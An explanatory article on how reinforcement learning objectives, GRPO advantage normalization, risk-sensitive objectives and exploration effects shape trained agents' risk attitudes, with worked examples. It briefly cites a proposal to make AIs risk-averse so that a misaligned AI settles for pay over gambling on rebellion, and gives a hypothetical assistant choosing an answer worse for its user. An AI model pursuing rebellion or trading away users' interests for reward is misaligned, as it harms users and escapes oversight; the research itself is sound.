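# How reinforcement learning objectives and advantage normalization shape the risk attitudes of trained agents

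## Risk attitudes and how reinforcement learning trains a model

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. Developers now apply this method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after the models have learned to predict text.

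An agent's risk attitude is how it ranks options with a known result against options whose result depends on luck. Most people are at least moderately risk-averse, though they differ a good deal, as the research organization Rethink Priorities notes in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. For a trained agent, the training rule itself may increase or decrease risk aversion. This has some practical importance because Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AIs risk-averse about money and computing power, so that an AI with bad goals would settle for modest pay instead of gambling on a rebellion.

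### A sure amount against a gamble

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain payoff of 0.4 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. (Forethought uses the same choice in dollars, with $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100.) The gamble's average payoff, or expected value, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

An agent is risk-neutral if it values a gamble at its average payoff. A risk-neutral agent takes this gamble, because the average payoff of 0.5 is more than 0.4. An agent that values gambles below their average is risk-averse, and one that values them above their average is risk-seeking. A gamble's certainty equivalent for an agent is the sure amount that the agent finds as good as the gamble. Here it is 0.5 for a risk-neutral agent, lower for a risk-averse one, and higher for a risk-seeking one.

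A single choice doesn't always reveal an agent's risk attitude. An agent that takes the sure 0.4 must be risk-averse, since its certainty equivalent is at most 0.4. But an agent that takes the gamble could be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. For example, an agent with a certainty equivalent of 0.45 is mildly risk-averse and still gambles. To measure the attitude, an experimenter has to vary the sure amount and find the point at which the agent switches.

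The usual model of risk attitudes is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each payoff. The agent picks the option with the highest average utility, and the curvature of U determines its risk attitude. If U is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral. If U is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before, the agent is risk-averse. With U(x) = √x, for instance, the gamble has an average utility of 0.5, the same as a sure 0.25, so the agent takes the 0.4. If U is convex, each extra unit adds more than the last, and the agent is risk-seeking. With U(x) = x², the gamble's certainty equivalent rises to about 0.71. Adding a constant to U or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choices.

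One concave function matters more than the others in what follows. Constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, is the utility function

U(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how strong the aversion is. Forethought uses α = 0.01 per dollar as its main illustration. Take a fair coin flip for $100, and start the agent at zero. Winning has utility 1 − exp(−1) ≈ 0.632 and losing has utility 0, so the average is about 0.316. The sure sum with that utility is −100 × ln(1 − 0.316), or about $38. This agent prefers $40 in hand to the coin flip, though only just.

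"Constant" means that the agent's risk aversion doesn't change with its wealth. Any wealth the agent already has multiplies exp(−αw) by the same factor in every outcome, so the ranking of the options stays the same. A CARA agent therefore accepts the same bets with $1 in the bank as with $1 million. But the square-root agent values the $100 coin flip at $25 when it has nothing and at within a cent of $50 when it has a million dollars.

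The size of the stakes still matters under CARA. With α = 0.01, a 50% chance of $1 is worth 49.9 cents, which is nearly risk-neutral, but a 50% chance of any sum, however large, is worth at most about $69. With α = 0.000001, Forethought calculates that an agent is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001. So an agent that looks risk-neutral in a test with small sums may be very cautious with large ones.

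Work on reinforcement learning often covers CARA and its risk-seeking counterpart with one formula. The agent maximizes (1/λ) ln E[exp(λR)], where R is the total reward and E denotes the average. The agent is risk-averse when λ is negative and risk-seeking when λ is positive. In the running example, the certainty equivalent is 0.38 for λ = −1 and 0.62 for λ = +1, and it approaches the plain average, 0.5, as λ approaches zero.

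An agent that counts each unit of payoff equally can still be cautious if it distorts the probabilities. In a theory John Quiggin proposed in 1982, now known as rank-dependent utility, the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, built a version with no curvature in the payoffs. If an agent of Yaari's type gives the top prize a weight of 0.35 when its true probability is 0.5, it values the running gamble at 0.35 and takes the sure 0.4. It also values a coin flip for $1 at 35 cents and a coin flip for $1 million at $350,000. A CARA agent's proportional discount would grow with the stakes, so an experimenter can tell the two apart by changing the sums. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common objective in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, is also a form of probability weighting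 that averages the return over the worst fraction τ of cases. With τ = 0.8 the running gamble scores 0.375, and with τ = 0.5 it scores zero, because the worst half of the cases are all losses.

### How training turns rewards into updates

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities determine the probability of every possible answer. This probability distribution is the policy, and training changes it. An episode is one run from prompt to finished answer, and its return is the total reward, with later rewards sometimes discounted. Language models are normally trained without discounting, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because developers score the answer as a whole. When the only reward arrives at the end,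 the return equals that reward.

The standard goal is to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over prompts and the answers the policy might give. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so policy gradient methods estimate the direction of improvement from samples. The model answers some prompts. For each answer, the training program computes which change to the model's parameters would make that answer more likely (the gradient of log π, where π is the policy). It multiplies each change by a weight that depends on how good the answer was, adds up the weighted changes, and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction.

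The simplest weight is the return itself, but it is noisy. Suppose the agent in the running example takes the gamble half the time and the sure 0.4 half the time. A won gamble gets weight 1, the sure option gets 0.4, and a lost gamble gets 0. No weight is negative, so an update never directly makes the chosen action less likely. Most updates make it more likely, and the useful signal lies in small differences between updates.

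The remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward. The baseline is a reference value such as the average reward, which is 0.45 here. The result is called the advantage, and it determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages a sampled answer. The won gamble has an advantage of +0.55, the sure option −0.05, and the lost gamble −0.45. Averaged over wins and losses, the gamble's advantage is +0.05.

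Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action being evaluated. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of one option lowers that of the other, and the effect of adding a constant to every weight cancels out over many samples. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the general derivation.

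### The GRPO advantage

Methods differ in where they get the baseline. An older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network to save memory and computation. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares the answers with one another. They used 64 answers per question. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, later used 16 to train its reasoning models. If the rewards are r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of answer i is

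A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. The formula contains two operations that are worth keeping apart. Subtracting the group's mean is mean-centering, which is a baseline of the familiar sort. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is group normalization.

For example, a model might give eight answers to a math problem, with two right answers that score 1 and six wrong answers that score 0. The mean is 0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G when k of the G answers are right. Here that is √12/8, or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages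 sum to zero.

The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives the following advantages.

| Right answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | GRPO: right / wrong | Mean-centering only: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |
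| 0 or 8 | 0 | no update | no update |

A group whose answers are all correct or all wrong produces no update, because every answer gets the same reward. If a model solves a problem with probability p, this happens to a group of G answers with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is about 10% at p = 0.25 and about 66% at p = 0.05.

Liu and colleagues introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which keeps the mean-centering but drops the division by the standard deviation, as in the table's last column. They objected that group normalization gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Dr. GRPO also drops a division by answer length, which has no direct bearing on risk. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls Dr. GRPO a widely used variant.

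Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, narrows the gap in average advantage size between lopsided and evenly split groups but does not reverse it. Ignoring signs, the average GRPO advantage is 0.66 when one answer in eight is right and 1.00 when four are. With mean-centering alone, the figures are 0.22 and 0.50. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. This is true of the rare answer in a lopsided group, such as the +2.65 for one success in eight, but not of the group's average. Whether this narrowing amounts to a risk attitude depends on the induced objective h(p), the function of the success rate p whose gradient the training rule follows on average.

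A pass/fail reward is 1 if an automatic checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. Liu and colleagues used exactly this rule for math problems. *DeepSeek-R1* added a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and a coefficient β sets its strength. β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* and zero in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. Many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

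### Three sources of randomness

The word "risk" causes trouble in this subject because an agent's reward can vary for three separate reasons. They correspond to the three factors in the textbook formula for the probability of an episode:

P(episode) = P(starting prompt) × P(the agent's actions) × P(the world's responses).

If half the rewards in a training log are 1 and half are 0, the cause might be chance in the world, meaning outcomes that the agent does not control. For example, a model acting as a trader could buy the same share every time, in the same words, and see the price rise half the time. The cause might instead be the model's own sampling. A model could get a single math problem with a fixed answer right in half of its attempts because it draws its tokens at random. The rewards might also differ because the prompts do, if half the problems are easy enough that the model always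 solves them and the rest are so hard that it never does.

The three logs look identical, but GRPO treats them very differently. In the trading case, the positive and negative advantages fall on the same words and cancel, so the group produces no net update. In the single math problem, the update makes right solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. In the mix of easy and hard problems, all the answers in each group get the same reward, so nothing changes. A claim about how a method "handles high-variance rewards" could therefore be true of one of these cases and false of the other two.

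Ordinary math training involves almost no randomness in the environment. When a language model writes a token, the next state is just the old text plus that token, and a reliable checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Rewards vary because the model samples its answers and the prompts differ in difficulty. In the running example, the environment itself is random, because the coin flip doesn't depend on what the model writes. A model that always takes the gamble makes the same choice every time, but its reward still varies with the coin. Evidence about how a training rule treats a model's unreliability on math problems therefore doesn't support conclusions about gambles without a further argument.

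A usable claim about an agent's risk attitude names both the quantity at stake and the source of the risk, for example "risk-averse in dollars, over price changes that the agent does not control." Suppose a designer sets the reward to the square root of the dollars an agent earns. A sure $40 then brings a reward of about 6.3, and a 50% chance of $100 brings 5 on average, so an agent that maximizes its average reward takes the $40. That agent is risk-neutral in reward but risk-averse in money, and anyone who describes it only as "risk-neutral" will mispredict how it handles a budget. Forethought's proposal concerns resources such as money and leaves open what the AI ultimately wants them for.

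A standard view is that an agent trained to maximize expected reward becomes risk-neutral in reward, because the objective depends only on each option's average reward. Work on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning supports a second view, that the designer chooses the risk attitude, since a designer can replace the average with an exponential utility or CVaR. A third view, specific to GRPO, is that dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the shape of the objective and so introduces a risk attitude, whether or not anyone intended it. A fourth view is that pass/fail rewards leave the risk attitude undetermined, because every utility function that assigns 1 a higher utility than 0 ranks options by their chance of passing. On this view, training on such rewards cannot determine how the agent will treat gambles with more than two payoffs.

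## The view that maximizing expected reward makes agents risk-neutral

The case for this view rests on the objective. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant et al., 2025) draws the usual contrast between classical reinforcement learning, which maximizes expected return, and risk-averse agents, which sometimes give up expected value to reduce their risk. A classical agent has no reason to accept a lower expected return for either a safer outcome or a long shot.

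### Only the average counts

Take the running choice between a sure 0.4 and a gamble that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the policy takes the gamble with probability q, its expected reward is

J(q) = 0.5q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.1q.

J(q) is a straight line that rises until q = 1, so the best policy always gambles. The formula doesn't depend on how widely the payoffs vary, so replacing the gamble with a sure 0.5 or a 1% chance of 50 would leave J(q) unchanged. All three options therefore have a certainty equivalent of 0.5.

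Longer episodes don't change the argument, since the objective is still a plain average over episodes. Penalizing variance or giving extra weight to the worst cases would require a different objective.

The average training update also depends only on expected reward. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of gambling, and q is the probability of gambling, the slope of J with respect to that parameter is q(1 − q)(0.5 − 0.4), or 0.025 when q is one half. The 1% chance of 50 gives the same slope, although the individual updates are far noisier.

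But when the averages are equal, the objective does not distinguish between the options. If the alternative to the gamble is a sure 0.5, J(q) is 0.5 for every q, so always gambling and never gambling are both optimal. Other features of the training procedure, including luck, then determine which policy the agent learns.

### Neutral in reward, but not always in money

Designers compute reward from another quantity, such as dollars, points or a user's satisfaction. If the reward is f(money), an agent that maximizes expected reward behaves exactly like one with the utility function f over money. This is why the square-root reward in the earlier example made an agent risk-averse in dollars.

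Caps and floors on reward have similar effects, and a designer may add them without thinking about risk. Suppose the reward equals the dollars earned, up to a maximum of 50. A sure $40 brings a reward of 40, while a 50% chance of $100 brings only 25 on average, so the agent takes the sure $40. Now suppose there is no cap, but every loss counts as zero. A coin flip between winning $100 and losing $200 has an average reward of 50, so the agent prefers it to the sure $40 even though the flip loses $50 on average. Rewarding the agent only for reaching a pass mark can also change its attitude to risk.

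The agent's risk attitude also depends on whether the curve applies to each payment or to the total. Suppose an agent faces 100 separate choices between a sure $40 and a 50% chance of $100. If its reward is the sum of the square roots of the payments, it takes the sure $40 every time. If its reward is the square root of the final total, gambling every time is better than never gambling, because the 100 gambles mostly average out. They bring in $5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $500, compared with a certain $4,000.

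*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that simply maximizes a sum of rewards, in an environment that ends the episode when the agent's budget runs out. In one example, an AI assistant loses its user once the user's accumulated satisfaction is used up. Asking for more detail always earns 1 point. A moderate answer earns 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

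Suppose the user has 10 points of satisfaction left and the assistant has one answer to give. Because the assistant can't lose more than those 10 points, the moderate answer is worth 8 points to the assistant on average and the detailed one 9. It therefore gives the detailed answer, which is worse for the user on average and has by far the worst possible result.

With the same numbers but 1,000 rounds to come, caution earns more expected reward. A 5% chance of losing the user would forfeit about 350 points on average, while ten harmless requests for detail would forfeit only about 60. The assistant is risk-neutral in the reward it collects in both situations, but that reward relates differently to the user's satisfaction. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that the agent's owner may face a similar gap, for example if the owner remains liable for debts after a bankruptcy has ended the agent's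 task.

### Risk about timing

Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. This leaves the agent risk-neutral about the size of a reward that arrives at a fixed step, but makes it risk-seeking about when a reward of fixed size arrives.

If success is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, certain success at step 10 is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349. An even chance of success at step 1 or step 19 has the same average time but is worth (0.9 + 0.9¹⁹)/2 ≈ 0.518. The agent prefers this gamble because succeeding nine steps earlier adds 0.551, while succeeding nine steps later subtracts only 0.214. Certain success would have to come at about step 6 to be worth as much as the gamble. With a penalty instead of a reward, the preference reverses, and the agent prefers the certain penalty at step 10.

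Economists call gambles over when a fixed reward arrives time lotteries. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) note in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* that anyone who maximizes expected discounted utility must be risk-seeking about them. In their experiment, which paid people according to their choices, almost all subjects violated this prediction. An agent that maximizes expected discounted reward may therefore gamble on timing where most people would not.

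The effect is small when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, the two options are worth 0.904 and 0.908. The effect disappears without discounting, which is how language models are normally trained. A designer who wants an agent to finish quickly without favoring uncertain timing can replace discounting with a fixed penalty per step, because the average total penalty then depends only on the average number of steps.

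### The objection from learning

The argument so far applies to an agent at the optimum. An agent that is still learning has to find out how much reward each option gives, and if it sees only the results of its own choices, those choices limit what it can learn.

Suppose a learner tries the sure 0.4 and the gamble once each, records the average payoff of each, and from then on always takes the option with the higher average. Half the time the first gamble loses, leaving its average at 0, so the learner switches to the sure option and never sees the results that would correct its mistake. If the first gamble wins, the learner continues, but later losses can still pull the average below 0.4. Overall, the learner abandons the gamble for good with probability about 0.75, even though the gamble is the better option. A learner that overrates the gamble tends to correct its error, because it keeps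 taking the gamble and sees more results.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has once sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They offered it as an alternative to the usual explanation that people and organizations are cautious by character. *Learning to deal with risk* also found, in simulations of two standard families of learning models, that choices were risk-averse on average when the options had equal means.

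Jerker Denrell proved in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) that a risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure thing over an equally good gamble with symmetric payoffs, even if it follows an optimal learning policy. Trying a disappointing option again means giving up expected reward, and at some point the information is no longer worth the loss. So an agent that starts out not knowing the odds can maximize its expected reward and still end up choosing the safe option more often than not. An experimenter who saw only its choices would call it risk-averse, although the same agent would be indifferent if it knew the odds.

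The direction of the bias depends on how the gamble's payoffs are distributed. Denrell found that risk-seeking can emerge when the payoffs are negatively skewed, so the gamble usually pays a little and occasionally loses a lot. For example, a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 9 otherwise has an average of zero, but most learners see several wins before the first loss.

*Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (Niv, Joel and colleagues, 2002) found the effect in simulated bees. The study built on an experiment with real bumblebees in which every blue flower held 2 microliters of sugar solution, while a third of the yellow flowers held 6 and the rest held none. The averages were equal, but about 85% of the bees' visits were to blue flowers. The usual explanation is a concave utility function for nectar. Niv and colleagues left that out and used the amount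 of nectar as each simulated bee's reward. A genetic algorithm, which breeds the best performers and adds random mutations, then shaped the bees' learning rule by selecting for nectar intake over 500 generations.

The evolved bees then chose between two flower colors with the same average amount of nectar. Every flower of one color held 0.5 microliters, while half the flowers of the other held 1 microliter and the rest held none. The bees consistently preferred the constant color. They might have learned during evolution that constant flowers are richer, so the researchers evolved new populations in a world without variable flowers, where one color always held 0.8 microliters and the other 0.3. Those bees also preferred the constant color.

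The reason lies in how the bees updated their estimates. In simplified form, a bee changes its estimate W of a flower color after a reward R by the rule

W ← W + η(R − W),

where η is the learning rate. Evolution pushed η to about 0.8, because the better color changed during each bee's life and slow learners missed the change. At that rate a single empty flower cuts an estimate of 0.5 to 0.1. The bee then mostly avoids the color, and the estimate stays low. Niv and colleagues proved that under this rule the variable flower gets less than half the visits at any learning rate above zero, and fewer as the rate rises. Their proof assumes that the other flower is perfectly constant and makes mild assumptions about how estimates turn into choices. Slower learning weakens the bias without removing it.

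Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved a stronger result for an ε-greedy learner that averages all past rewards from each option. The learner picks the option with the highest average with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random. The proof assumes that ε shrinks to zero slowly enough that exploration never stops entirely, that a sure option has the highest expected payoff or ties for it, and that the other options have symmetric payoffs. Under these conditions, the probability that the learner picks the sure option approaches one. For example, given a choice between a certain 0 and a coin flip between +1 and −1, it eventually picks the 0 almost every time.

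Their proof tracks the running total of the coin flips. While the total is positive, the learner flips in nearly every round and the total moves quickly. Once it is negative, the learner flips only when it happens to explore, so the total barely moves and stays negative for a long time. The learner can therefore avoid an option only because its feedback is noisy. *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) applies the result to recommendation systems, which could favor a platform's own brand merely because the platform measures that brand's quality more precisely.

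### How much exploration is enough

The theorem applies in full only when the options have the same expected reward. If the risky option has a higher expected reward, the same learner eventually settles on it because it never stops exploring completely, but this can take a long time. Haupt and Narayanan simulated a choice between a sure payoff of 0 and a risky payoff spread evenly between −1 and 1.2, which averages 0.1. They found a large bias toward the sure option before the long-run guarantee took effect.

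When the options tie in expected reward, more random exploration does surprisingly little to correct the learner's avoidance of the coin flip. Suppose ε stays at 0.1 forever. The learner flips the coin in 95% of rounds while the total is positive and in 5% while it is negative. In the long run, the total is above zero with probability √0.05/(√0.05 + √0.95), or about 0.19, and the coin flip makes up about 22% of choices. With ε at 0.5, its share is about 43%. The share reaches 50% only when the learner chooses entirely at random.

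Haupt and Narayanan describe two corrections that work better. The first divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the learner chose that option, so results from rarely chosen options count for more. This makes the total equally volatile on both sides of zero and restores risk neutrality, but only when there are two options and exploration fades slowly. In their simulations, it worked when the exploration rate ε fell roughly as 1/√t and failed when ε fell as 1/t. Dividing by the full probability overcorrects and makes the learner risk-seeking, even though it removes the bias in the payoff estimates.

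The other correction is optimism. The learner adds a bonus to each option's average, and the bonus is larger for options it has tried less often:

average + ρ√(log t / N),

where N is the number of times the learner has chosen the option and t is the number of rounds. An option that started badly gets another chance once its bonus has grown enough. With a large enough ρ the learner is risk-neutral among any number of equally good options. In the simulations ρ = 2 was enough and ρ = 0.02 was not.

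Denrell's model implies that agents also take more risks when they see the payoffs of options they didn't choose, as one would expect if their bias against risk comes from missing evidence.

### Tests in deep networks and language models

*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment with five deep-network agents that had built-in memory, each trained with a different risk setting. They trained on many bandit problems, which are repeated choices between options whose payoffs the agent has to discover. Each problem offered an option with a certain payoff and a risky one. The agent with the neutral setting appeared slightly risk-averse. The hot stove effect predicts a deviation in this direction, but a small deviation in a single agent could just as well come from imperfect training.

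Part of the mechanism is clear in language models, which stop exploring too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model delegated work to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds, and one peer was better. A standard algorithm with an optimism bonus mostly chose the better peer and occasionally checked the other. The language models settled on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

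*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found similar behavior when two options paid equally often. GPT-4.1 split its choices 55% to 45% on average, but individual runs tended to stick with one option. The standard deviation of the share between runs was 40 percentage points, compared with 18 for people.

Neither experiment shows whether such models come to prefer safer options. When both options are equally noisy, early commitment can favor either one. It can create a bias toward safety only when one option is noisier than the other, as when a model chooses between a gamble and a sure payoff. The tendency to commit early can also change. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that letting models think before choosing led to more deliberate exploration and better results.

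In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between a sure payoff of 0 and a gamble over 100 rounds. One gamble paid 1 with probability 0.9 and lost 10 otherwise, so its expected payoff was slightly below 0. The models took it in 74% to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and on how its history was presented. Another gamble lost 1 with probability 0.9 and won 10 otherwise, so its expected payoff was slightly above 0, but the models took it in only 14% to 49% of rounds.

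This looks like risk-seeking in one task and risk aversion in the other, much like the pattern Denrell predicted for skewed gambles. But the models also saw what the option they didn't choose would have paid, so missing evidence can't be the cause. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute the pattern to recency. The models mostly chose whatever had paid best in the previous round, and 90% of rounds contained no rare event.

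In these language-model experiments, the models learned from the record of earlier rounds, with their parameters fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters, and the hot stove argument only partly applies to it. A policy gradient method doesn't need a stored average for each option that could go out of date. Whatever happened earlier, the average update still makes the gamble more likely if the gamble has the higher expected reward. But the update gets weaker as gambling gets rarer. In the running example, its slope falls from 0.025 at q = 0.5 to about 0.001 at q = 0.01, where only about 8% of groups of eight answers would contain a gamble and the other groups would produce no update. An unlucky start could therefore leave a model on the sure option for a long stretch of training, even though the objective favors the gamble throughout.

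## The view that designers choose the risk attitude through the objective

A designer who wants a cautious or a bold agent can build that preference into the objective. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning does this by replacing expected reward with another way of scoring the distribution of returns. As early as 1972, Howard and Matheson showed in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* how to compute the best policy for an agent with constant risk sensitivity.

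The theory supports this view for an agent that reaches the optimum. But the available objectives rank many gambles differently, and some popular training methods don't find the optimal policy for their objective.

### Four ways to score a gamble

Howard and Matheson's agent maximizes the exponential-utility objective from the first section. When λ is small, this is close to the mean plus a term for the variance:

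(1/λ) ln E[exp(λR)] ≈ E[R] + (λ/2) Var(R).

The running gamble has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. With λ = −1, the approximation gives 0.375, close to the exact value of 0.38. The agent is indifferent between the gamble and the sure 0.4 at λ ≈ −0.82, and it takes the sure 0.4 at any lower λ.

An agent with a mean–variance objective maximizes the approximation itself, E[R] − c Var(R). When c is 0.4, the running gamble is worth 0.4. This objective is reasonable for small gambles but can go badly wrong for large ones. A free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 50 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 24.75, so its score with the same c is −9.4. The agent would pay 9 to get rid of the ticket, even though keeping it carries no risk of loss.

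Variance also counts deviations above and below the mean equally. An option that pays 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses 49 has the same mean and variance as the lottery ticket, so it gets the same score. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) note in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* that mean–variance objectives are known to underestimate the risk of rare catastrophes.

CVaR is the average outcome over the worst fraction τ of cases. For the running gamble, it equals (τ − 0.5)/τ when τ is at least one half. The agent is indifferent between the gamble and the sure 0.4 at τ = 5/6, and takes the sure 0.4 when τ is smaller.

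The fourth method leaves the rewards alone and changes how the agent learns from surprises. The simulated bees of the previous section moved their estimate W by a fraction of the prediction error, R − W. A risk-averse learner can multiply positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, with κ between 0 and 1, so that disappointments count for more. If it learns slowly, its estimate of the running gamble settles near the point where the two pulls balance:

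0.5(1 − κ)(1 − W) = 0.5(1 + κ)W, so W = (1 − κ)/2.

At κ = 0.2, the learner values the gamble at 0.4. As κ approaches 1, the estimate falls toward the worst possible payoff, and a negative κ makes the learner risk-seeking. *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* extends the idea by passing prediction errors through a utility function, which effectively transforms both the rewards and the probabilities. With a suitable function, the agent treats gains and losses differently, as people do.

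All four objectives can therefore produce an agent that values the running gamble at exactly 0.4. The next table shows how the same four agents value other gambles.

| Gamble | Average | Exponential, λ ≈ −0.82 | Mean–variance, c = 0.4 | CVaR, τ = 5/6 | Asymmetric errors, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% chance of 10 | 5 | 0.84 | −5 | 4 | 4 |
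| 1% chance of 50 | 0.5 | 0.01 | −9.4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 99% chance of 1, otherwise lose 49 | 0.5 | −43.4 | −9.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The exponential agent penalizes the rare large loss by far the most. The CVaR agent barely penalizes it, because a 1% event makes up little of the worst five sixths of cases. With τ = 0.05, it would value that gamble at −9. When the stakes grow tenfold, the values in the CVaR and asymmetric columns also grow tenfold, while the exponential agent's value only doubles. So a designer who asks only for a "risk-averse" agent leaves most of its behavior unspecified, and a test on one gamble can't distinguish these agents.

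### Training on the worst episodes

Tamar and colleagues derived a policy gradient for CVaR, which lets a designer train on this objective by sampling. If v is the τ-quantile, the return that the worst fraction τ of episodes don't exceed, then

gradient of CVaR = E[(R − v) × gradient of log π | R ≤ v].

In practice the training program runs a batch of episodes, sorts them by return and keeps the worst fraction τ. It weights each kept episode by its return minus the best return in that group. No weight is positive, so every update works by making the actions in bad episodes less likely.

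In ordinary policy gradient methods, any constant baseline gives the same average update. Here the baseline must be the quantile v, because changing the policy also changes which episodes count as the worst. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary method to the worst episodes without subtracting v can produce an arbitrarily large error.

They tested the method on Tetris, in which the player stacks falling pieces and clears a line by filling it. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so an agent could score more by letting the pieces pile up and clearing several lines together, but this risked losing the game. One agent maximized its average score over all games, and the other maximized its average over the worst 5% of games. Both started from the same partly trained policy.

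The CVaR agent had a lower average score, but its worst 5% of scores were better. The largest difference between the two policies was that the CVaR agent more strongly avoided wells, which are deep gaps between filled columns. A well can bring a high score once the right piece arrives, but it raises the board in the meantime. The designers produced the CVaR agent's attitude toward risk in points by changing the objective.

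### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Many agents use a value-based method instead of a policy gradient. They estimate the average return that will follow each action and usually pick the action with the highest estimate. DQN, the standard deep-network version, learns from single steps. For a step with reward r, it moves its estimate for the action toward r + γQ, where Q is its estimate for the best action in the next situation and γ is the discount factor.

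Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns rather than only their expected value. Earlier work had used return distributions for particular purposes such as risk-aware behavior. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued that the distribution matters to reinforcement learning as a whole.

The update works much as before. Suppose an action earns a reward of 0.2 and leads to the running gamble, with γ = 0.95. The agent multiplies each possible later return by 0.95 and adds 0.2. The resulting return is either 0.2 or 1.15, with equal probability.

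Bellemare and colleagues' algorithm, C51, represents a return distribution with 51 fixed return levels and learns a probability for each. If the levels are 0.1 apart, C51 divides the probability of a 1.15 return equally between 1.1 and 1.2. A later algorithm, QR-DQN, instead fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, so its outputs are quantiles such as the median or the 90th percentile.

It learns them by quantile regression. In simplified form, the estimate of the 90th percentile moves up by 0.9 of a step when a return is above it and down by 0.1 of a step when a return is below it. These moves balance out when 10% of returns are above the estimate.

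In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) introduced IQN, a network that takes any level u between 0 and 1 as an input and outputs the corresponding quantile of an action's return. During training, the program draws u at random, so the network learns the whole quantile curve. To estimate an action's average return, the agent draws levels uniformly and averages the outputs.

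These methods play much better than DQN. Across 57 Atari video games, the median score was 79% of a human player's for DQN, 178% for C51, 193% for QR-DQN and 218% for IQN. But all four agents picked the action with the highest average return, so a change of risk attitude can't explain the improvement.

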